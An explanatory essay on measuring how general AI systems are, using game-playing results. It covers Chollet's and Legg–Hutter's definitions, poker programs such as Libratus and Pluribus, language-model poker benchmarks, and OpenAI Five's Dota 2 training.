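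The full version measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, relative to the shortest program that does well enough on the test. *Priors* are the share of that program that the system contained before training. *Experience* is the amount of new and relevant information that training added, on the same scale. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program that someone would still have to write if they had the untrained system and the shortest program that performed perfectly in training. It runs from 0, when training covered everything in the test, to 1.

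Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 at a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The first needed priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5. The second needed priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.4, so it scores (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.5. By this measure the first is three times as intelligent, although they would probably draw a match against each other. A program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility scores zero, because nothing in the game is new to it.

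Chollet applies the word "intelligent" to the system that learns, and calls what it produces a "skill program". AlphaZero's learning system is its training method, and the network that beat Stockfish is a skill program. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how intelligent the network is, because it is only the product of the system that learns.

Nobody can calculate intelligence exactly under Chollet's definition, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet also accepts that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge is impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether an idea as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it. Chollet claims only that the definition is useful, and it has mostly guided the design of tests,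 including ARC-AGI-3, which is made up of unfamiliar games.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object that such tests predict too little. They compared language models' scores on Chollet's earlier puzzles with people's preferences between the models' answers, and found that the models with better scores were often not the ones people preferred. They propose measuring generality directly, as average performance over a broad and changing set of tasks, without assuming that an underlying trait called intelligence explains it. People's preferences are a rough measure of ability, since people also favor answers for their tone and length, but the objection is a serious one for anyone who mainly wants to know what AI can do. A model that had studied nearly everything and could do most intellectual work would be general AI by the usual definition, even if it had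 learned inefficiently.

The choice between efficiency and breadth matters less for the champions in Musk's series, which do poorly on both.

### Scoring one player on many games

The AI researchers Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of breadth in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a weighted sum:

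Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment with its own rules and rewards, and V is the agent's expected reward there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent needs to do well in many simple environments to score well, because even excellent performance in a single complicated one adds almost nothing to its score.

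Schaul and colleagues point out that nobody can compute K in general, and that the measure ignores time, so an agent that took a century over each move would score as well as one that made the same moves instantly. Their practical version uses games written in a special description language. A computer draws games at random, favoring simpler ones, and averages the agent's scores. A game counts as simpler if its description is shorter and it takes less time to run.

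Each agent gets a fixed amount of time per game. It begins in a learning phase, where its score doesn't count, and decides when to switch permanently to a phase where it does. An agent that plans well without practice can switch immediately, while one that learns by trial and error can spend most of its time practising. This also removes any advantage in playing badly on purpose at first to show a large improvement.

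This nearly reverses Musk's series, in which games with more degrees of freedom count more. Go would carry some weight because its rules are short. Dota 2 takes so much code to describe that a random draw would almost never produce it, so winning at it would add very little.

The proposal has its own weaknesses. Whoever designs the description language decides which games are common, and limiting time during the test doesn't limit preparation beforehand. Chollet warns that developers who have the program that generates a test's levels can produce as much practice material as they like, so a high score could again come from practice rather than general ability. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all possible minds on a single scale, and would instead measure intelligence over the range of tasks that matter to people.

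### Are abler systems also more general?

An average can hide specialisation, because a program may score well overall by excelling at a third of the games and failing at the rest. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in their scores. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the same pattern in game-playing programs. He compared the results of 23 programs on 49 games with five levels each. The programs came from a 2015 competition that tested entrants on games that were new to them.

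The average correlation between tasks was 0.106, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single factor explained 22% of the differences. Success at one game was therefore a poor guide to success at another, and Hernández-Orallo concluded that even the best entrants were not really general players. Stronger groups of programs were not clearly more or less general than weaker ones. He found a faint sign of more generality when he matched the stronger programs with harder tasks, but 23 programs are too few to settle the question.

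A language model that does well on one test, by contrast, tends to do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But the pattern may be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the share of variation explained by the main factor on four benchmarks fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. Those figures come from only eight and four models respectively.

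Strong correlations between models' scores on different tests don't prove that each model has one general ability. Newer models tend to be larger and to have more training of every kind, which raises all their scores together, and companies tune their models for well-known tests. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a measure that applies to one system at a time. It separates *capability*, the difficulty of the tasks a system can manage, from *generality*, how consistently it manages tasks up to that difficulty. If two systems each answer half the questions on a test correctly, one that gets the easier half right is more general than one whose correct answers are scattered across easy and hard questions.

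The same score can therefore be stronger evidence of general ability for one kind of system than for another. A win at one game predicted little about how the competition's programs would do at the next, whereas language models that score high on one test tend to score high on others, at least on the kinds of test that researchers have compared.

### How far should a win move the odds?

A result is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, and multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers below are only illustrative, and they start from even odds that AI systems are becoming general.

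| Result | Probability if AI is becoming general | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialised agent wins its game | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 53% |
| A specialised agent fails to win | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| An agent succeeds at a held-out game | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| An agent fails at a held-out game | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 31% |

A specialised agent's win at a game barely raises the odds that it has general ability, because the win was likely even without such ability. Laboratories choose games they expect to win, and they can improve an agent's play with expert knowledge, practice and hardware. These help much less with a *held-out game*, which developers keep out of training to test whether skill transfers, so success there multiplies the odds of general ability by six.

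With these numbers, it would take about fifteen wins to move the odds as far as one success at a held-out game, and only if each win were independent evidence. In practice the wins are not independent, because once a method has won at Go, people should expect it to win at some similar games whether or not AI is becoming general.

The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the method or the trained agent is supposed to be general. AlphaZero's win at shogi would have been unlikely if its method had worked only for Go, so it was good evidence that the method was more general. It was almost no evidence about whether a trained agent could do anything else, because DeepMind had trained a new agent for shogi.

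A test is good evidence about the trained agent only if success is unlikely without general ability. The game should be new to the developers as well as to the agent, or the developers may have solved the problem themselves. The agent should play without retraining and with about as much practice as a person would get. It also helps if outsiders choose the games and publish every result, so a laboratory can't report only its successes. Hernández-Orallo recommends many simple tasks over a few hard ones, because hard ones tend to lead researchers to build specialised systems.

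Testers should also fix the computing budget and disclose the *harness*, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A harness with a built-in map or a list of good strategies supplies prior knowledge that the model may lack.

Making a test harder doesn't necessarily make it more informative. If a game is so hard that an agent would succeed 2% of the time with general ability and 1% without it, success would be rare and would only double the odds that the agent has general ability. Keeping a game out of training doesn't guarantee an informative test either. If the game differs from a training game only in its artwork, an agent might succeed half the time without any general ability, and the ratio of the two success rates would fall from 6 to 1.2.

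## What did winning at poker take, and what carried over?

AlphaZero's method assumes that both players see the whole board, so poker needed a different one. The standard test was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player gets two private cards, five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which beat professionals at this game in 2017, and Pluribus, which beat them at the six-player version in 2019.

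### Why looking ahead fails when cards are hidden

Look-ahead search works in chess because a position has the same value whatever the players might have done elsewhere in the game. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards.

Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 with either the best possible hand or a worthless one. An opponent who calls risks $100 for a chance of winning $200. If the player bets only with the best hand, the opponent should always fold, and the best hand earns nothing beyond the $100 already in the pot. If one bet in three is a bluff, an opponent who calls wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 two-thirds of the time. That averages out at zero, so the opponent gains nothing by calling more or less often. If the player bluffs more, the opponent profits by always calling. A program that considered only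 the cards in its hand could not work out how often to bluff.

The opponent also needs to mix calling and folding, because a player who always folds can be bluffed every time, and one who always calls loses a bet to every strong hand. If the opponent calls half the time, a bluff wins $100 as often as it loses $100, so bluffing gains nothing on average. Neither player can then do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call such a set of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players alternate seats.

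Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, use rock-paper-scissors to show how ordinary search goes wrong. In their example, the first player chooses in secret and then the second player chooses. A program searching one move ahead for the first player might assume that the second will play each option a third of the time. All three options then have a value of zero, so the program may as well play rock every time. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper. The value of having chosen rock depends on how often the program chooses it, so the program can't look up a fixed value at the end of its search.

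### Learning from regret

Poker programs find good mixes through self-play, using *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). CFR builds on a simpler rule called regret matching, in which an action's *regret* is how much better it would have done than what the player did.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Suppose that in the first round a player chooses rock and the opponent chooses paper, so the player scores −1. Rock has a regret of 0 because the player chose it. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The rule is to choose each action in proportion to its total regret so far, ignoring negative totals. The regrets add up to 3, so in the next round the player chooses rock with probability 0, paper with 1/3 and scissors with 2/3.

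Say the player then picks scissors and the opponent picks rock, so the player loses again. Rock would have done 1 better and paper 2 better, so the totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors. The next mix is therefore 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If both players follow the rule, their latest mixes may keep changing, but each player's average mix over all the rounds approaches a third for each option, which is the equilibrium.

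The average works because total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks toward zero. Once neither player could have gained more than 0.01 per round by always choosing the same option, neither can gain more than 0.02 per round by switching away from their average mix while the other plays theirs.

CFR applies this to every decision in a game. The version behind Libratus and Pluribus samples hands instead of going through the whole game tree each time:

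1. The program sets all regrets to zero, so both sides begin by choosing at random.
2. It deals a hand and picks one player whose strategy it will update. The other player follows the current mixes.
3. At each of the first player's decisions, the program tries every available action and plays each one out to the end of the hand.
4. It averages the results, weighted by the current mix, and adds to each action's regret the difference between that action's result and the average.
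5. It passes the average back to the player's previous decision, where it serves as the result of the action that led there.
6. It recalculates the mixes from the new regrets, swaps the players' roles and deals again.

If folding, calling and raising produce −1, +3 and −5 on the first pass, their average is −1, so the regrets are 0 for folding, 4 for calling and −4 for raising. The program will then call whenever it reaches that decision, until other deals change the totals. It keeps a single mix of actions for each information set, whatever cards the opponent holds. "Counterfactual" refers to the third step, where the program works out what would have happened if it had chosen other actions. It can do this because it controls both players.

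### Shrinking the game, then solving part of it again

Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 10¹³ decision points. Researchers came very close to solving it with a variant of CFR. The no-limit game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to visit even once. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how Libratus dealt with this in three stages.

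The first was *abstraction*, which means replacing the game with a smaller one that keeps most of its strategy. Libratus's smaller game allowed only certain bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical. It grouped the 55 million combinations of private and shared cards in the third betting round into 2.5 million buckets, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million. It kept all the card distinctions in the first two rounds, where there are fewer combinations. Running CFR on this smaller game produced what Brown and Sandholm call a *blueprint*, a strategy that was detailed for the early rounds and rough for the later ones.

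The second stage was *subgame solving*. On reaching the third betting round, Libratus built a more detailed version of the rest of the hand and solved it while the opponent waited. But the best strategy for the rest of a hand can depend on what the players would have done in parts of the game they never reached, as Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had been following the blueprint, so an opponent who hadn't could exploit them.

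Libratus solved the rest of the hand with an extra rule. Whatever cards the imagined opponent held, it could either play on or stop and collect what those cards were worth under the blueprint. To do well, the new strategy had to ensure that the opponent gained little by playing on with any cards. It was therefore about as good as the blueprint against any cards the opponent might hold, and usually better.

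Brown and Sandholm tested this on three small versions of hold'em, where they could calculate exactly how much each strategy would lose to a perfect opponent. Solving the end of a hand without the extra rule cut the loss from 91 to 6 thousandths of a big blind per hand in one game but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. The safer method reduced the loss by more than three-quarters in all three games.

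Real-time solving also let Libratus respond to bets missing from its abstraction. If it had prepared for bets of $100 and $200 and the opponent bet $150, it could add the $150 bet and solve again. Earlier programs rounded to the nearest size they had prepared for. In another small game, solving again instead of rounding cut the loss to a perfect opponent from 1,465 mbb to 119.

In the third stage, Libratus chose three bet sizes each night and calculated responses to them. It picked sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in its blueprint. It mostly did not try to exploit the professionals' mistakes, because doing so would have created weaknesses in its own play.

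Real-time search made a large difference. Playing only from its blueprint, Libratus roughly tied with Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. With real-time search, it won by 63 mbb per hand.

### Two wins over professionals

Adding players removes the guarantee that an equilibrium strategy won't lose. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player chooses a point on a ring and tries to be as far from the others as possible. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player chooses a point from a different equilibrium, they probably won't end up evenly spaced. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong human players consistently rather than to find an equilibrium.

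With six players, searching to the end of each hand would also have taken too long. Pluribus searched only partway, then assumed each remaining player could choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. A lopsided strategy scored poorly in this search because an opponent could switch to a strategy that exploited it. The method came from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), which had developed it for two players. Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on the one it had, so that its bets would not give its cards away.

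| | Libratus | Pluribus, one copy against five people | Pluribus, five copies against one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 120,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Opponents | 4 specialists in the two-player game | 13 professionals, five at a time | 2 professionals, 5,000 hands each |
| Average win per hand | 147 mbb | 48 mbb | 32 mbb |
| Chance of doing this well by luck alone | 0.02% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Computing before play | over 15 million core-hours | 12,400 core-hours | the same |
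| Processors during play | 100 | 2 | 2 per copy |

At the stakes in the Libratus match, 147 mbb is $14.70 a hand, or about $1.76 million in chips over 20 days. Libratus beat each of the four players individually. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. It won 48 mbb a hand with a standard error of 25, and its win over Chris Ferguson, one of the two solo opponents, was small enough to be luck. These results also depended on AIVAT, a statistical method that estimates the effect of lucky cards and removes it. But Pluribus won in both formats, and its results held steady over 12 days against people who could look for weaknesses in a strategy that never changed.

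Pluribus is also the cheapest of the well-known game champions. Brown and Sandholm put the cost of computing its blueprint at about $144 in rented cloud time. AlphaGo needed a large cluster of machines just to choose its moves. Six-player poker has more players than Go, and hidden cards, yet it took much less computing. Anyone who treats a win at a freer game as a sign of more powerful AI has to explain why.

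### How much of the method was about poker?

Brown and Sandholm wrote that Libratus's techniques were not specific to poker and used no human data or expert knowledge. This is true of CFR and of the rule for solving the end of a hand, neither of which refers to cards. But the finished program contained many choices that only make sense in poker. Brown and Sandholm took most of its bet sizes from the best earlier poker programs and grouped hands with a method similar to one from their own earlier programs. Pluribus's four ways of playing on are standard poker styles.

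The search also relies on hold'em having few possible private hands. A player has two private cards, so a program can list every hand the opponent might have and keep a probability for each. In Stratego, the opponent's pieces can start in far too many arrangements to list.

The finished strategies were useless for anything else. A blueprint is essentially a huge table that gives the probability of each action in each poker situation, so it contains nothing a program could use to play bridge, let alone bargain over a price. Pluribus could not even reuse Libratus's strategy, although their games had the same cards and ranking of hands, so it started again from random play. It did reuse code, most of which came from earlier game-solving work in Sandholm's laboratory. Its creators also drew on their experience, which helps to explain why Pluribus's blueprint needed less than a thousandth of the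 computing that Libratus had used.

### From poker to Scotland Yard, Stratego and Diplomacy

*Student of Games* (2021) is the clearest case of the method carrying over. It describes a single algorithm for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a game in which a team of detectives chases a fugitive around a map of London and the fugitive's position is usually hidden. The algorithm combines CFR with AlphaZero's kind of learning. It starts with a small part of the game tree, then alternates between running CFR on that part and extending it along promising lines of play. A neural network estimates the values of positions at the edge of that part. In games with hidden information, the network's input includes what each side could believe about the other, as well as the visible position.

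Student of Games beat the strongest openly available poker program and the best existing program for Scotland Yard. It was strong at chess and Go but weaker than the best specialised programs. Its designers proved that its play approaches perfection as computing power and the network's accuracy increase. The same procedure handled games with and without hidden information, which is good evidence that the method is general. As with AlphaZero, though, each game needed its own trained network, so the network trained on poker could not play Scotland Yard.

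DeepMind's DeepNash, from 2022, aimed for a Nash equilibrium in Stratego, as the poker programs had in poker, but it used a different method that involved no searching ahead. It played against itself with a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy, which kept its strategy from cycling endlessly, as can happen in games like rock-paper-scissors. Once its play settled, the resulting strategy became the new reference and the process began again. DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on an online Stratego site and reached third place in the site's all-time rankings. It was still weaker than the very best players, whom Ataraxos surpassed in 2025.

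Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, played Diplomacy, which is further from poker. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They make private deals before each turn, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces anyone to keep a promise. Brown, who had moved to Meta, worked on the project. Cicero planned its moves with a method derived from regret minimisation that favoured moves like those people make. It needed this because self-play alone can lead to conventions that human players don't share, much as people in the ring game can settle on different evenly spaced arrangements.

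Regret minimisation could not write messages or interpret those of other players, so Cicero needed a language model trained on tens of thousands of human games and the messages sent in them. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of players with more than one game. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes this as human-level play. Some of poker's mathematics was still useful, but the ability to negotiate came mainly from human language and human games.

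### Did the methods serve finance and negotiation?

Brown and Sandholm suggested in 2018 that their methods could help with business strategy, negotiation, pricing, finance, cybersecurity and military planning, because all of these involve hidden information. They tested the methods only on poker. Companies soon tried to apply them elsewhere. Carnegie Mellon licensed the technology exclusively to Strategic Machine. Brown and Sandholm held shares in that company and a stake in a second licensee, Strategy Robot. In 2018 the US Army gave Strategy Robot a two-year contract worth up to $10 million.

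These deals show that buyers were interested, but not that the methods worked outside games. No public result for finance or negotiation compares with the 120,000 hands Libratus played. The best-documented commercial use is in poker. GTO Wizard, a company that sells study tools to poker players, built its own program that combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with deep learning. The program calculates strategies in real time for different numbers of players, amounts of money and tournament formats.

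Poker was easier to automate than a negotiation because CFR needs a complete list of possible actions, a payoff for every ending, and rules exact enough to simulate the game an enormous number of times. Someone negotiating a lease can propose a clause that nobody had thought of, and may not know what the other side would give up to get it. Both sides can also gain from a good agreement, which removes the guarantee that made equilibrium play safe in two-player poker. Brown and Sandholm point out that nobody knows an efficient way to find an equilibrium in such games in general. Auctions and pricing problems with fixed rules are more promising, though economists were applying equilibrium theory to those long before Libratus.

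### General-purpose models at the table

General-purpose models, by contrast, have been trained on a great deal of text about poker, along with nearly everything else, but most have had little or no training aimed at playing it well. Several contests now pit them against one another. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced a two-player hold'em tournament for eight leading models on Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched in 2025 with chess as its first game. OpenAI's o3 won an earlier five-day contest between nine chatbots, but TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that most of the models struggled with bluffing, betting position and basic maths. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* test, 17 models play 20,000 hands at a ten-player table.

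Such contests rank the models but don't show how good any of them is, because the winner may only be the best of a weak field. Measuring their skill requires a strong common opponent. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard's program, without tools or advice. Li and colleagues later tested newer models against the same program, both alone and with help from a set of expert rules. The table converts all the results to mbb per hand.

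| Player | Average loss per hand to GTO Wizard's program |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 57 mbb |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert rules | 80 mbb |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with expert rules | 87 mbb |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 mbb |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 mbb |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 mbb |
| Slumbot, a specialised program that won the last yearly poker contest, in 2018 | 194 mbb |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 mbb |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 mbb |
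| A player who always folds when facing a bet | 646 mbb |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 mbb |

GPT-4, released in 2023, lost twice as much as a player who folded every hand. Three years later, GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth as much as GPT-4. It still lost heavily by poker standards, since Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual winnings at around 50 mbb per hand. These results are from March and May 2026, and newer models may lose less.

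On these figures, GPT-5.3 did better than Slumbot, but the comparison overstates how well it plays, because GTO Wizard's program stays close to equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an equilibrium player but loses every round to anyone who notices the habit. The benchmark likewise penalises a model for choosing an action that loses money, but not for choosing reasonable actions in the wrong proportions.

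Provost and colleagues found that the models get the proportions wrong. When the opponent raised before any shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost all the rest. An observant opponent could fold whenever it raised again, so a human professional might win more from GPT-5.3 than its score suggests. The models seemed to choose each play based only on the cards they held, without accounting for how they would have played other cards. Ordinary look-ahead search fails at poker for the same reason.

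The models also made errors that no specialised program makes. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours and described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair.

They were also expensive. Provost and colleagues spent $1,041 on GPT-5.3's 5,000 hands, about seven times the estimated cost of computing Pluribus's whole blueprint. GPT-5.3 took more than five minutes per hand on average, while Pluribus needed about 20 seconds to play all six seats. Pluribus can only play poker, while GPT-5.3 can also write software or explain a tax form. But Pluribus is far better value for anyone who only wants a good poker player.

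Li and colleagues instead argued that the models play poorly because they have the relevant poker knowledge but often apply the wrong part of it during play. Their harness, PokerSkill, identifies the model's situation and gives it only the advice that applies, drawn from about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand. It also rules out actions that seem unreasonable. The harness cut the models' losses by 49% to 61%, although the result for Claude Opus 4.7 is uncertain, with a margin of error of 64 mbb.

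PokerSkill runs no solver during play, but its authors wrote every rule, and some of them are experienced players who had studied solvers' strategies for years. Some of the improvement therefore comes from their knowledge, and indirectly from solvers, rather than from the models. Still, rule-based poker programs have usually been weak on their own, so the models probably added some judgement about how to use the rules.

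Another option is to give the model a solver. Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, trained a model first on examples of good play and then with reinforcement learning. Its explanations improved, but its play remained inaccurate by game-theoretic standards. It did much better with an external solver.

A general-purpose model can also write a poker program instead of playing. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked leading models of 2025 to write one, gave them five rounds to improve their code, and entered the programs in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most successful program. The programs played only one another, so the tournament did not show how close any of them came to playing as well as Pluribus.

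## What did Dota 2 and League of Legends add?

Dota 2 and League of Legends hide information, as poker does, but a match is half an hour or more of continuous play, while a poker hand ends after a few decisions. The two games are similar. In both, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one character, called a hero in Dota 2 and a champion in League of Legends. The teams' bases are in opposite corners of the map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Weak computer-controlled soldiers march steadily out of each base. Players earn gold by killing them and spend it on items that make their characters stronger.

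In both games, players act simultaneously, and a fog of war hides opponents who aren't near a team's own units. Before the match, the teams pick their characters in a *draft*, where the value of each pick depends on what both teams have already picked. Dota 2 had 117 heroes in 2019, and League of Legends has more than 160 champions. League matches are somewhat shorter than Dota 2's 45 minutes. Games of Legends' *T1 stats in Worlds 2026 Main Event* (2026) gives an average of just under 32 minutes for the South Korean team T1.

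The rules also keep changing. Every few weeks the developers release a *patch*, a new version that may strengthen or weaken characters or alter the items and the map. A patch can ruin a League strategy overnight, which doesn't happen to chess openings because the rules of chess stay the same. Games of Legends' *Picks of the week* (2026) lists professional League tournaments running on two different versions in the same week.

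### How OpenAI Five played

OpenAI Five received the state of the game as numbers rather than as images of the screen. Through Dota 2's programming interface for computer opponents, OpenAI gave the program about 16,000 numbers 7.5 times a second. These included the position, health and attack strength of up to 189 units, but left out anything the fog hid from its team. A human player has to collect the same facts by moving the view around the map and clicking on one unit after another. Berner and colleagues used the interface because they wanted to study planning rather than vision, and because drawing the screen in every training game would have multiplied the computing bill many times.

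The neural network had 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most were in one layer that carried information from step to step, so that earlier observations could affect later choices. Five copies of the network played together, one for each hero. They received nearly the same inputs, plus a marker for the hero each one controlled.

OpenAI's engineers wrote fixed rules for which items to buy, the order in which to improve a hero's abilities, and how to move the courier that delivers items, so the network did not make every decision. These rules, the limit of 17 heroes, and the ban on a few items removed a good deal of freedom from the game. The figure of 8,000 to 80,000 actions per step counts only the actions that remained.

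### Rewards and practice

The training method was *proximal policy optimisation*, a standard form of reinforcement learning that OpenAI later used on language models. It makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the network had predicted, and it limits how much the network can change in one update.

A win was worth 5 points to every hero on the team, but most of the reward came from smaller events. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold, so 1,000 gold early in a match was worth slightly more to that hero than winning. The researchers set these values at the start from their own knowledge of Dota 2. Because heroes grow much stronger during a match, the researchers also shrank the smaller rewards by 40% for every ten minutes played. Otherwise, the large rewards late in a match would have kept the network from learning from the opening.

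A setting named *team spirit*, written τ, controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own points + τ × team average

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ at 0, the first hero keeps all 10. With τ at 0.3, it gets 7.6 and the others get 0.6 each. With τ at 1, everyone gets 2. Low team spirit worked better at first, because each hero could more easily learn which of its actions had earned rewards. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 as training went on, so that the heroes would act for the good of the team.

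OpenAI also had to choose how much weight to give distant rewards. It began with a horizon of about one minute, so rewards much further off counted for little, and ended with 14 minutes. In a separate test, Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with horizons longer than its original three minutes. It won more often with each increase, up to 12 minutes, the longest they tried. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can connect actions to results thousands of steps later, though smaller rewards along the way helped a lot. In a small experiment where the only reward was for winning or losing, an agent still learned to beat a simple program with hand-written rules, but it needed far more practice.

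By the time OpenAI Five beat the world champions, it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months, according to OpenAI (2019). A professional who played ten hours a day for ten years would play for about four years in total. Updating the network took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or roughly 7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. This was about 30% of the cost of the training run, and most of the rest went on playing the practice games.

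OpenAI found that Dota 2 mainly required scale, rather than the new ideas it had expected to need, such as methods that plan at several levels of detail. This supports the weak reading of the argument from games, that wins show training methods can cope with more freedom. Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as long as computers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. OpenAI also used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block. It trained the control program entirely in simulation, then ran it on a real hand. The method was therefore useful outside games, but both projects depended on a simulator that could supply huge amounts of practice.

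### Carrying skill across new rules

Dota 2 and OpenAI's own software both changed during those ten months. Retraining from scratch after every change would have taken too long, so the team developed a set of techniques it called *surgery* for adapting a trained network to new inputs, new actions or a larger design.

If one unit in the network computes 2*a* + 3*b* from two inputs, and a patch makes a third input, *c*, worth knowing, the engineers add *c* with a weight of zero. The unit now computes 2*a* + 3*b* + 0*c*, and the network plays exactly as before. Training then changes the zero to a more useful value. The engineers introduced new actions in a small share of practice games and slowly raised that share to 100%, because a sudden change could make the network unlearn strategies that were still good. They carried out more than twenty of these operations, and moved to the latest version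 of Dota 2 only eight days before playing the champions.

OpenAI describes this as transfer learning, and it is, though only between similar tasks. OpenAI Five kept what it had learned on one version of Dota 2 and used it on the next, whereas AlphaZero's shogi network started from random numbers. But engineers worked out by hand how to add each new item or ability to the network, and the game stayed mostly the same. League of Legends has different characters, items and abilities, so almost none of OpenAI Five's inputs would apply there.

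After the championship match, Berner and colleagues trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for the original network, and the new network won over 98% of its games against the original. Some of the saving came from having already settled the design, but the result also suggests that a network that carries its old skill through many changes can get stuck at a lower level than one trained from scratch.

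A second, more surprising kind of transfer was unplanned. OpenAI Five could play alongside people without further training, although it had only ever trained with copies of itself as teammates. OpenAI had considered showing this in 2018 but had assumed it would need special preparation. The human players reported feeling supported by their AI teammates. But the game and map were the same as in training, so this shows flexibility only within Dota 2.

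### Beating the champions and playing the public

Strong human teams beat earlier versions of OpenAI Five in long games. In August 2018 it won three games against such teams, in 17, 22 and 25 minutes, and lost five, all of which lasted more than 35 minutes. Early in training it had learned to force large group fights instead of building up resources. This strategy won quickly if it produced a lead, but a team that avoided the early fights could pull ahead, and the program had no good way to recover. It lost one of the five games partly because the audience chose heroes for it that it would play badly, as OpenAI reported at the time.

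By April 2019, OpenAI had given the program eight times as much training, and it had learned to gather resources when it was behind. Its two wins over OG took 38 and 21 minutes. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG had chosen an unusual line-up to exploit the program's suspected weaknesses. The choice may have hurt OG more than it helped, since OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning the first game rose from 53% to 65% after OG picked its first hero.

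The small pool of heroes made the draft much easier for a computer. Irpan (2019), an AI researcher, pointed out that with 17 heroes a program could evaluate every possible pair of teams. There are 4,900,896 pairs, and OpenAI calculated the chance of winning with each one in advance. With all 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ pairs, over four billion times as many, so the program would have needed a way to judge line-ups it had never evaluated.

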